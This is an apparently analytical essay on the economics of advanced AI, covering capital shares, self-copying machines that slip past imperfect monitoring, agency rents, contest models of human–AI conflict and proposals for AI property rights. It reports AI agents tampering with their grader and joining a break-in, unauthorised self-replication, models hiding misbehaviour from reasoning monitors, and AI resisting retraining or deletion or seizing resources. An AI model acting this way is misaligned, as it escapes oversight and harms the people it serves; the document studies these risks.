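| 30 | 8,103 | 444 | 5.2% |
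| 40 | 162,755 | 732 | 0.45% |

The two are equal when t = ln(99)/0.25, or after about 18 years. The change is easy to overlook for the first decade, at the end of which people still own almost nine tenths of everything. After 40 years they own less than half a percent, although nobody has taken anything from them and they are more than seven times as rich as at the start.

When people and AI need the same thing and its supply is fixed, a fall in people's share of wealth can leave them with less of it in absolute terms. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become unaffordable while total output grows. Suppose people and AI each spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting land. After 40 years, total wealth and the rent are both about 1,600 times as high, but people have only 7.4 times as much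 to spend. The share of the land they can afford has fallen from 99% to 0.45%, the same as their share of wealth. If they needed a tenth of the land to feed themselves, they could no longer afford it after about 27 years, even though their wealth would have almost quadrupled.

Kulveit and colleagues add that businesses might stop supplying some goods for people if human customers became a tiny part of the market. The equipment and supply chains that people need to survive could then deteriorate.

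None of this would happen if AI expanded into places and materials that people do not need, such as deserts or outer space. The outcome also depends on who owns the land. People who owned it outright and refused to sell could live on it, or collect the rising rent and see their wealth grow much faster than 5%. One remedy Korinek proposes is a "human reservation", which would give people restricted property rights. Another is a regular subsistence income, though a cash payment would have to rise with the price of land and energy.

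Scarcity also makes "seven times as rich" ambiguous. Korinek expects the price of what machines use to fall faster than the price of what people use. A price index weighted towards chips would then show people becoming much richer even if they could afford less food.

The gap between 30% and 5% growth is a large assumption. If people and AI earned the same return, the gap could come only from differences in how much they consumed. If both earn 30%, AI consumes nothing and people consume 4% of their wealth a year, human holdings grow at 26%. AI then takes 115 years to catch up, and after 40 years people still own about 95% of the total. For their holdings to grow at only 5%, people would have to consume a quarter of their wealth every year or earn much lower returns.

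According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek treats companies such as Google and Facebook as the closest thing today to artificially intelligent agents, and calculates that this part of the economy grew at double-digit rates over a decade in which the human part almost stagnated. But people own the shares in those companies, so they received the returns. His estimate shows that one part of an economy can grow much faster than the rest, but it is little evidence of whether investors would be shut out of that growth.

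### Whether investors could keep up

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital would not keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly land. They seemed well placed to own industry too, because it needed huge investments. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, often without violence, because factories and railways grew far faster than farms and mostly belonged to other people.

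Millidge argues that nobody can own a little of the whole economy by buying an index fund. Much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new companies, which outsiders can't invest in early and which may need little outside money. Even today no fund holds every start-up in Silicon Valley.

Owners also have trouble charging the full value of what they provide. Landlords could take almost everything tenant farmers produced beyond subsistence, because harvests were predictable and the farmers had nowhere else to go. But landlords didn't know what a factory on their land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, even if people own all of it at first.

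Small losses would then compound. If 1% of the value created in each round of growth goes to newcomers, the original owners' share falls by 1% a round and halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents in today's economy probably keep less than half of the new value, and if they kept exactly half, their share would drop below 1% after seven rounds. This arithmetic assumes that the original owners never regain what they lose. When human entrepreneurs displace one another, the money stays among humans, and the old rich can invest in the next generation of founders. The human share goes to zero only if AI systems can keep what they gain and people win little of it back.

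In a discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about the historical comparison. One objected that the heirs of the nobility are doing very well, with enough money for a life of leisure. Another replied that this is true only of the families who still hold British titles, and that most of the old landowning class is gone. Millidge accepts that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, and thinks people could also enjoy great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He says that to keep their power, people would have to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build such AI, but thinks firms might end up building it by gradually giving AI systems more autonomy.

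The case for diversified ownership is stronger if it doesn't rely on individuals choosing the right shares. Korinek and Lockwood recommend government investment funds and universal basic capital, meaning broad ownership of AI companies, as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. People who own part of an AI company share in its gains even if their wages collapse, and the government has less need for taxes that discourage investment. Growiec and colleagues add that individuals should not be able to sell their stakes, because ownership would then become concentrated again. They cite a proposal to make large firms give part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone.

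Such a fund could avoid Millidge's indexing problem if the law gave it a stake in every company, including new ones founded by AI. If this did not slow growth, a permanent claim to 10% of all capital in the 40-year example would be worth about 16,000 units at the end, more than 20 times what people own without it. A fund that held only companies run by people would divide a shrinking share of the economy equally.

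### Taxing capital that AI owns

People could also receive income from capital they don't own. In the second stage of their analysis, Korinek and Lockwood suppose that autonomous AI produces most economic value and absorbs a growing share of resources. A tax on human consumption then raises too little, so the government taxes AI's capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, because taking more now lets people consume more but leaves less capital to grow.

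In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, ρ, which economists often put at about 4%. The result is easy to derive if utility is the logarithm of consumption. People consume τK, where τ is the tax rate and K is AI capital. If K would grow at rate g without the tax, it grows at g − τ with it. Per unit of increase in τ, a small increase adds 1/τ to utility each year, or 1/(τρ) in total after discounting, but the slower growth lowers the total by 1/ρ². The two effects balance when τ = ρ. If AI capital grows at 30% before tax, a 10% tax yields two and a half times as much as a 4% tax at first, but less after about 15 years.

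In the 40-year example, a 4% tax from the start would slow the growth of AI holdings to 26%. By the end, it would raise about 1,300 units a year, more than everything people would own by then. People could therefore prosper while owning hardly any capital, as long as a government acting for them could still set the tax and make AI pay it. Korinek and Lockwood assume the government can, and write that even in an economy dominated by AI, human values and time preferences determine the best policy.

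## Owners' control over machines: capital does what the firm decides

A tax on machines or a share in an AI company gives people an income only if the machines produce what people want. Growth models assume that they do, because in these models the firm decides what to produce, such as cars, and its machines produce it.

The assumption that capital does what the firm decides is close to true for lathes and lorries. Macroeconomists assume the same of employees, who do sometimes ignore instructions. If workers wasted 5% of their hours every year, economists would record this as lower productivity. Output would be somewhat lower, but its growth rate wouldn't change. Disobedient machines wouldn't change the growth rate either, if the share they wasted stayed constant. That share might grow, however, if the machines used the resources they diverted to make more machines like themselves.

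AI agents already depart from their instructions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A growth model could represent the break-in only as OpenAI's own choice.

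### An economy whose machines copy themselves

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, start from a simple economy and hand one of the firm's decisions to software. Hardware H and electricity E produce output F(H, E), and each unit of output can become either a consumption good or a new unit of hardware. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so replacing it takes H units of output. Only one unit of electricity is available, and people own both the electricity and the firms. They can therefore consume

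C = F(H, 1) − H

Consumption is highest when one more unit of hardware adds exactly one unit of output, just enough to replace itself.

Let f(e) be the output of a machine that receives e units of electricity. If f(e) = 4e/(1 + e), for example, a machine never makes more than 4 units however much electricity it gets, and H machines sharing one unit equally make 4H/(1 + H) in total.

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Consumption |
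| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The efficient economy has one machine and consumption of 1. With three machines, output is higher, but all of it goes to replacing them.

If firms decide how to divide their output between machines and consumption goods, competition leads to the efficient economy. A machine, a consumption good and a unit of electricity then each cost 1. A firm pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, and sells one new machine and one consumption good for a total of 2.

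Ely and Szentes then let software make this division. An AI with parameter h turns the first h units of output into copies of its own machine, each with the same software, and the rest into consumption goods. The firm decides only how much electricity the machine gets, and can still unplug it. No machine owns anything or competes directly with people. Ely and Szentes contrast this with Hendrycks's concern, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), that AI may be fitter than people.

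A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and makes consumption goods with whatever is left, so an economy of such machines is efficient. But a small error in copying the software could produce a machine with h = 1.5, which turns one unit of electricity into 1.5 copies and only 0.5 consumption goods. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices would keep such variants from spreading. The economy is evolutionarily stable if a small number of variants cannot outgrow the other machines.

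### When buyers can read the software, and when they can't

In Theorem 1, buyers know the h of every machine, and the efficient economy can then be stable. Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing and all others sell for 1. A firm that runs the h = 1.5 machine on one unit of electricity pays 1 for the electricity and earns 0.5 from the consumption goods and nothing from the copies. No other amount of electricity makes the machine profitable, so the firm leaves it unplugged and the variant dies out.

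The theorem shows only that some prices keep the variant from spreading. The efficient economy is also in equilibrium if every machine sells for 1, whatever its software. The firm with the variant then sells 1.5 machines and 0.5 consumption goods for a total of 2, the same revenue as its competitors, and has no reason to unplug it. If the variants keep running, each one becomes about 58 after ten generations. Perfect information lets the market contain self-copying machines, but nothing in the model guarantees that the market will settle on prices that contain them.

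In Theorem 2, buyers cannot tell machines apart at all. Every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity, so any machine with h above 1 outgrows the efficient ones. The only stable economy consists of machines that turn all their output into copies, which leaves nothing for people to consume. In the example, there are three such machines, and each gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes exactly one copy. A variant can't make more than one, because a third of a unit of electricity produces only one unit of output.

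People still own all the electricity and all the firms, and can unplug any machine they like, but their property has become worthless. A machine can make at most 4 units, and the first 4 go into copies, so it produces no consumption goods however much electricity it gets. The price of electricity is therefore zero. People are guaranteed all income because they own the capital, but that income is zero.

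### Almost perfect monitoring

Ely and Szentes treat partial information as the realistic case, since in practice buyers would know something about the machines. Before buying a machine, buyers see a signal of how many copies its maker produced. The signal equals the true number plus a random error between −a and a. Efficient machines make one copy each, so their signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers treat every signal in this range as normal, because in equilibrium only efficient machines are on sale.

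A variant that makes h copies, with h above 1, passes as normal if its error is no larger than 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. Even if buyers destroy every batch of copies with an abnormal signal, the average number of copies that survive per variant is

h × G(1 + a − h)

Ely and Szentes use this as a lower limit on the variant's growth, since buyers could be more lenient. If this limit exceeds 1 for any h, the efficient economy is unstable.

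At h = 1 the expression equals 1 and its slope is 1 − g(a), where g is the probability density of the error and a is the largest possible error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it falls to zero at a and the slope is 1. A machine that makes slightly more than one copy therefore gains in proportion to the extra copies, with almost no added risk of detection. Some variant can always invade, however small a is. According to Theorem 3, the only stable economy is again one in which machines make only machines.

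In their survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) called this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A later version of the survey omits the model.

### How quickly would variants spread?

Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is unstable, but they don't estimate how long it would last. The calculations below use their formula but are not in their paper.

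Take errors with a triangular distribution, in which small errors are the most common and the density falls in a straight line to zero at −a and a. A variant that makes 1 + d copies then has a probability of d²/(2a²) of being caught, as long as d is less than a. Its growth factor is at least

(1 + d) × (1 − d²/(2a²))

When a is small, this is largest when d is about a², and the variant then gains about a²/2 per generation. The last column of the table is for a population that starts with one variant for every million efficient machines.

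| Largest error, a | Extra copies made by the best variant | Gain per generation | Generations until variants equal efficient machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 19% | 10.4% | about 140 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | about 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | about 276,000 |

Making monitoring ten times as accurate slows the invasion about a hundredfold. When a is 0.1, the invasion takes more than two centuries if a generation lasts a month, but less than eight years if a generation lasts a day. These times apply only if buyers destroy every suspicious batch, and the invasion would be faster if buyers were more lenient. The times also don't cover what happens once variants are common, when prices would change and new variants could build on earlier ones.

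If errors are instead uniform between −a and a, the probability of catching a variant is d/(2a), which rises in proportion to the extra copies. With a at 0.1, a machine that makes 2% more copies loses 10% of its batches, and its numbers shrink by about 8% per generation. Whenever a is below one half, the lower limit on growth is below 1 for every variant. The proof of instability then fails, and if buyers destroy suspicious batches, the efficient economy survives.

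The density of a uniform error is 1/(2a) up to the edge, where it drops to zero. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, which rules out such a drop. Their argument would also work with a drop if the density at the edge were less than 1, but when a is 0.1 the uniform density is 5. So their claim that even the slightest loss of transparency leads to catastrophe depends on the shape of the errors as well as their size. Errors with many independent causes usually become gradually rarer towards the extremes, which fits Ely and Szentes's assumption. Rounding errors are closer to uniform.

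The result also depends on buyers trusting normal signals completely. With triangular errors and a = 0.1, they accept any signal up to 1.1. If they instead destroyed every batch with a signal above 1.08, they would lose 2% of the efficient machines' copies, but also 4.5% of the copies made by a variant with h = 1.01, which would more than cancel the variant's 1% advantage. Replacing the lost machines would reduce consumption by about 2% in the example. No buyer in the model would adopt this rule voluntarily, because each believes that machines with normal signals are good. A regulator could require it, but it only works if machines can't learn to manipulate the signal.

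### Who makes the copies

Natural selection requires inheritance, which Ely and Szentes introduce by assuming that a machine installs its own software on all the hardware it builds. If a firm installed the software instead, a machine that built too much hardware would waste resources but wouldn't pass on its tendency to do so. People in the model also can't modify the software. In reality, people would notice total consumption falling even if they couldn't tell which machines were responsible, and a firm that had kept a verified copy of the original software could reinstall it.

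Ely and Szentes assume that humans control electricity, which they call a best case for people. This control doesn't help people, because firms allocate electricity by expected profit and can't tell which machines to unplug. The AI in the model also can't adjust h to prices or to its electricity supply. Ely and Szentes expect their main results to hold for more flexible software, which would only have more ways to invade.

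The literal case is robots that build robots, but Ely and Szentes also mention using AI to train AI. A model that writes training code or selects data for its successor could pass on some of its tendencies, but much less exactly than a machine that copies its own software, and companies still decide which models to train and run.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment selects. Selection by people may well favour obedience. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, points out that foresighted people can select AI for docility and non-aggression, even in a ruthless market. But it accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies.

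Breeders can also make mistakes. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that people can test complex AI only by its behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. It cites experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. These experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that selection is already under way. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) notes that regulators have no measurable threshold for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls.

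Ely and Szentes's economy has features of both scenarios, because people choose which machines to buy and power while the machines do the copying. People in Lo and Zhao's model have a more direct influence. Each copy of an AI model either performs a service for people, at the cost of a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. In each training cycle there is a probability p that a shared failure hits all the copies at once, and people can then restore some of them. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. If people offer no other rewards, selection favours a population in which the fraction of helpful behaviour is

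p/c − (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. Here h_A is the AI's ability to restore itself and h_H is people's ability to restore it. Helping people works like insurance. It slows growth in normal times but makes rescue more likely after a failure.

If p is 10% and c is 20%, the AI behaves helpfully half the time when people judge perfectly. That share falls to 39% when they judge correctly in 90% of cases. If the AI's ability to restore itself also grows to 30% of theirs, the share falls to 5%, and at 35% it is zero. Even an AI that can't restore itself stops helping once people's accuracy falls below about 74%.

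Small errors of judgement therefore do limited harm in this model, whereas they are fatal in Ely and Szentes's. Here, a copy that behaves selfishly slightly more often loses a proportionate amount of human help. But people may stop judging AI behaviour, because it takes effort and those who don't do it still share in the benefits.

Lo and Zhao find that when people's evaluations are imperfect, harsher punishment can favour AI that merely looks compliant or evades control. They cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it.

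### Would a superintelligence restrain itself?

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives a more hopeful argument, based on the AI's own control problems. It models a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People's strengths range from 0 to 1, and one AI wants only to make paperclips. If the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it takes everything.

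Gans then lets the AI start with no strength and pay to acquire it. The AI chooses the strength y that maximises what it can take from weaker people, less the cost c(y). Suppose people hold 10 units in total, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1. If c(y) = 4y², each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, so the AI becomes the strongest party, takes all 10 units and keeps 6 after paying for its strength. If c(y) = 10y², the AI stops at a strength of one half, takes 5 units, spends 2.5 of them on strength and leaves the stronger half of the population alone. A high cost of acquiring strength could therefore protect some people even from an AI that places no value on people.

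Gans next drops the assumption that the AI can strengthen itself directly. It can now improve only by switching on other, specialised AI systems, and gaining power takes a specialist in power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker, would want something other than paperclips and would take all the resources for itself. The paperclip maker can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on. It does use research specialists, because they have no power to seize anything, and they have the same reason not to create a power specialist of their own.

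Gans concludes that such an AI still couldn't take things by force and would get resources only through voluntary trade, so people couldn't end up worse off. That last step is doubtful even if the rest is right, since an AI could lawfully outbid people for land and energy.

Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that a superintelligent AI might be better than people at writing reliable goals for its creations. He answers that a power specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, and might keep accumulating power in case it was needed. The second is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate system, and commit its improved self to the original goal. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. If it is, nothing restrains the AI, and it takes everything whenever gaining power requires few enough resources.

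Exact copying might also avoid the problem. If a paperclip maker could run a million copies of itself, all with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, none would have a reason to take resources from the others. Gans's argument would then apply only if the copies still needed a power specialist with different aims. The argument also assumes that the AI understands the risk. A less capable AI might create a system it couldn't control, as people might, and people could build a power specialist themselves.

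Restraint by some owners may not prevent harm from other firms' products. Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, assumes that safe products are possible and that some funders will support them even at the expense of profit. He finds that an organisation formed by these funders still couldn't minimise the harm from profit-seeking firms' unrestricted products.

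### What principal-agent theory can say

Outside macroeconomics, economists have long studied how to get someone else to do what one wants. In a principal-agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent who has different aims and whose actions the principal can't fully observe.

For example, a project has an 80% chance of success if the agent works hard and a 40% chance if not, and the agent needs 1 unit of pay to make up for the effort. A principal who could watch the agent would pay just that. One who sees only the result, and can't fine the agent for failure, has to offer a bonus of at least 2.5 units for success, because hard work raises the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points and 40% of 2.5 is 1. With a bonus of 2.5, the agent earns 2 units on average, 1 more than needed to make up for the effort. Economists call this extra unit an agency rent. If agents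 could pay up front for the job, competition between them would drive the rent to zero.

Agency rents are one way AI systems could gain resources without any new legal right to property. An AI agent that receives no wage might still keep some extra computing time for its own purposes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets, some of them seek influence, and people gradually lose control.

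In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the idea that more capable agents would leave people worse off, saying it doesn't fit the large literature on agency. He finds it plausible that agents' rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of their work, so people would keep gaining from more capable agents. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, but the rents in them are modest. Hanson compares people to a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help managing a kingdom, and he doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer advisers.

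Carlier and Davidson (2020) reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them and later use them to influence the future or fight people. Agency theory measures how much an agent can extract, but doesn't cover what the agent does with it afterwards. For example, if an employee used their rents to buy a gun and shoot their employer, the size of the rents would not reflect the harm done.

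Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rents. They weakened the claim after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets nothing extra. They think competition could keep AI agents' rents low because AI is easy to copy, but that harder monitoring and more complex tasks could raise them. They found no economic research that estimated the net effect.

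The literature is less informative about accidents in which an AI does something its principal never thought of. Carlier and Davidson mention an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they rule out this kind of accident. Economists can add an unknown action to a model, but its harm then follows directly from the assumption. Hanson replied that simple models can still be useful, as supply and demand is, and that one could dismiss any theory by pointing to its untested assumptions.

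His point about perfectly rational agents is also weaker than it looks, because the principals in those models are usually perfectly rational too. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They add that small changes in the assumptions about effort and information can change the best contract completely. There is probably no general answer, then, to how large AI's rents would be.

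Economists also study incomplete contracts, which don't specify what should happen in every situation. For instance, a contract for a crop of peas may not specify what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts to the goals that designers give AI. In both cases, the agent can meet the stated requirements without doing what the principal wanted.

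Hadfield and Koh compare AI agents with employees and conclude that although AI agents optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They also see some advantages for the owner, since most people dislike work and need monitoring, while designers might build AI agents that never shirk. But AI agents may be able to cheat in ways that people can't detect, and copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once. A growth model can ignore disobedient employees because their effects average out across many firms, but mistakes shared by many copies would not average out.

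The law could make owners liable for what their AI agents do, but Hadfield and Koh point out that legal systems seldom hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. If an owner tells an agent to make a million dollars, it is unclear which of the agent's actions the owner should have foreseen. Holding owners liable for everything would encourage caution, but it wouldn't give them more control over their agents.

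Agency theory also normally assumes that courts will enforce any contract the parties sign. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, focused on this assumption in his reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so modest rents depend on institutions or rivals that can catch and punish them. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AI if they can't enforce contracts with it, but one of their readers doubted that people would notice in time. Carlier and Davidson themselves suggest that military security may be a better guide to these risks than employment, since guards have sometimes killed the kings they were supposed to protect.

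## Enforced property rights: no one can take what another owns

In a growth model, every claim to property holds without anyone to enforce it, so no output goes to locks, courts, police or armies.

Assuming that property rights are enforced is a sensible simplification for a peaceful country, where most owners spend little on protecting what they have and the risk of losing it hardly changes from year to year. The assumption is much stronger in arguments that people will live on capital income after full automation, because they would depend on someone to uphold their claims, possibly against AI systems far more powerful than the owners.

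### Production and fighting

From the late 1980s, the economists Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, and Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim built models without this assumption. In Hirshleifer's version, two sides each divide their resources between production and fighting, which covers anything that helps a side get more of the output. Everything they produce goes into a common pot. A contest function then gives each side's share of the pot from what each spends on fighting. If people spend F_H and AI systems spend F_A, people's share is

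F_H^m / (F_H^m + F_A^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive superior force is. If one side spends twice as much as its rival, its share is twice the rival's when m is 1 and 16 times the rival's when m is 4. In Hirshleifer's example, trenches and machine guns made m low on the western front in the First World War, while tanks and aircraft made it higher in the Second.

These economists wrote about people and states, but the example below applies Hirshleifer's model to people and AI, using numbers that are not his. People have 1 unit of resources, and AI systems, acting together, have 99. This is about the split that the dual economy described earlier reaches after 37 years. Each unit put into production yields one unit of output.

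Suppose m is 1. People put their whole unit into fighting. The AI systems then choose how much to put into fighting, F_A, to maximise their share times the output, F_A/(1 + F_A) × (99 − F_A). Their best choice is 9 units, which leaves 90 for production and gives them nine tenths of the output, or 81 units. People get the other 9 units, although they have produced nothing.

| Decisiveness, m | AI spending on fighting | Total output | People receive | AI receives |
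| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 93.3 | 2.8 | 90.5 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 95.7 | 0.8 | 94.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 97.1 | 0.2 | 96.9 |

Hirshleifer called the result in the first row the paradox of power. The poorer side in a conflict often gains on the richer one because it has less to lose by neglecting production. With m at 1, a hundredth of a unit of human resources adds about 0.001 units to human income if people spend it on production, and about 0.08 if they spend it on fighting. The AI systems own nearly everything that goes into the pot, so they lose more by moving resources from production to fighting. If people held 25 units and the AI systems held 75, each side would spend 25 on fighting and receive 25, even though the AI systems started with three times as much.

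The paradox disappears when force is decisive enough. Once m exceeds about 3.6, people end up with less than the 1 unit they started with. As m grows without limit, the AI systems need to spend only slightly more than 1 unit to take everything. This is close to the jungle economy of Gans, where the stronger party can take things without using any resources.

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between people and AI. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases might make m high. It would be lower if scattered groups of people could keep damaging the power lines and chip factories that AI systems need.

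Peace is possible in these models. Skaperdas found that two parties without property rights may both choose not to arm if arms are ineffective enough. When they do arm, the less productive party tends to end up with more power, because it gives up less by arming. Grossman and Kim modelled weapons and fortifications separately and found that property can be completely secure if defence is strong enough to make attack unprofitable. Even then, the fortifications use resources, which standard growth models don't account for.

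### What the contest example leaves out

The example assumes people and AI are equally skilled at fighting. With m at 1, people would get about 3 units if each unit spent by AI were as effective as ten spent by people, and slightly less than 1 if it were as effective as a hundred. Greater skill can therefore cancel the paradox of power even when force is not very decisive.

In the example, fighting also destroys only the resources each side puts into it. If it ruined a fifth of output as well, people would receive 7.2 units instead of 9 and AI 64.8 instead of 81, so both would have a reason to settle.

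Extinction is a more serious omission, since the contest function always leaves people some share. When m is 1, the AI systems receive 81 units but could produce 99 if there were no people to fight, so eliminating people would gain them 18 units in every round. When m is 4, they would gain only about 4. The AI systems therefore have a stronger motive to eliminate people when people can take a larger share, unless the attempt would take too many resources or be too risky.

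The example also starts with AI systems that are already rich and act as one. Rival AI systems might ally with people, which would help the weaker side. Gans points out that an AI starting with no strength has to get its first resources from the weakest people, without spending any, before it has enough to challenge the strong. He notes that philosophers usually expect it to do this through persuasion or trade.

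### A case for giving AI systems property

Peace between humans and AI systems might last if both gained more from it than from fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could bring this about by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the first. That system can pursue its own goals only by preventing this. In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans and AI each choose either to ignore the other or to attack it, which means trying to disable it permanently. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack.

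| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment can't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

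A legal right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Suppose humans keep most of what an AI produces but treat it well enough that it obeys. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting back, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack would yield humans 5,000, they can give up 1,500 and meet both conditions. If it would yield 3,999, no transfer meets both. The AI would also know that humans could revoke the right later.

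Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because trade makes both sides better off. A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would be left to punish a successful attacker. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one that gives an AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could confiscate what it earned.

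The figure of 1,667 depends on an odd assumption that an attack at any stage replaces everything the attacker has earned so far with a flat total of 5,000. If the attacker could keep its earlier gains, it would compare 5,000 with the value of the trades still to come, and cooperation would require that at least 1,667 worthwhile trades always remain. An AI that could foresee when it would stop needing people would attack once fewer than that remained, and people who expected this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round.

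They also ignore discounting, writing that it would generally only increase the number of trades required. That is true when future trades lose value slowly. But if each trade is worth over 0.06% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth less than 5,000, no matter how many there are. With one trade a day, 0.06% per trade is a loss of about 20% a year. An AI that could make seized resources grow by 30% a year would do better to attack, unless the gains from trade grew quickly too. Faster growth can therefore make seizure more tempting, though the payoffs are only schematic.

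Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies continued to have things to offer each other, and it is disputed whether the same would be true of humans and AI.

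Whether an AI would still want human work depends partly on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for mathematics, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it gains more by taking over the power supply and letting them starve.

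Even in the favourable case, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights early, while people could still easily exploit them. Because people would be giving up that advantage, the grant would be a more believable sign of peaceful intent.

Their argument covers only moderately powerful AI, which could threaten people but would still risk something in a war. Of an AI that needed nothing and could win while losing almost nothing, they write, "We are dead either way." They accept that property could help a moderately powerful AI become that strong. To prevent this, they would deny AI any right to improve itself, copy itself without oversight or keep its activities private, and would fine it heavily for trying to gain power. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple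 the production of advanced chips, since losing the chips would harm AI more than people.

Fines deter an AI only if courts can tell which AI broke the law. *How to Count AIs* addresses this by proposing A-corps, which are companies managed by AIs. Each A-corp must have identifiable human owners, and a digital certificate ties each of its actions to the company. AI managers that need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals would have a reason to keep it within the law.

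*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI own its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the computing resources it needs to exist. No one could take these from it, just as no one may violate a person's body. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the common worry that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. It argues that an AI with rights could still have an off-switch, because the law already balances rights against one another and limits them through due process. However, a powerful AI might still stop people from using the switch, even if the law allowed them to.

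### Peaceful bargains that leave people worse off

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee people a good deal. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting and will accept any settlement that gives it more. If AI had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect 79.2% and people 0.8%. Both sides would then do better with a settlement that gave people 1% than with war, even if people had owned everything before AI arrived.

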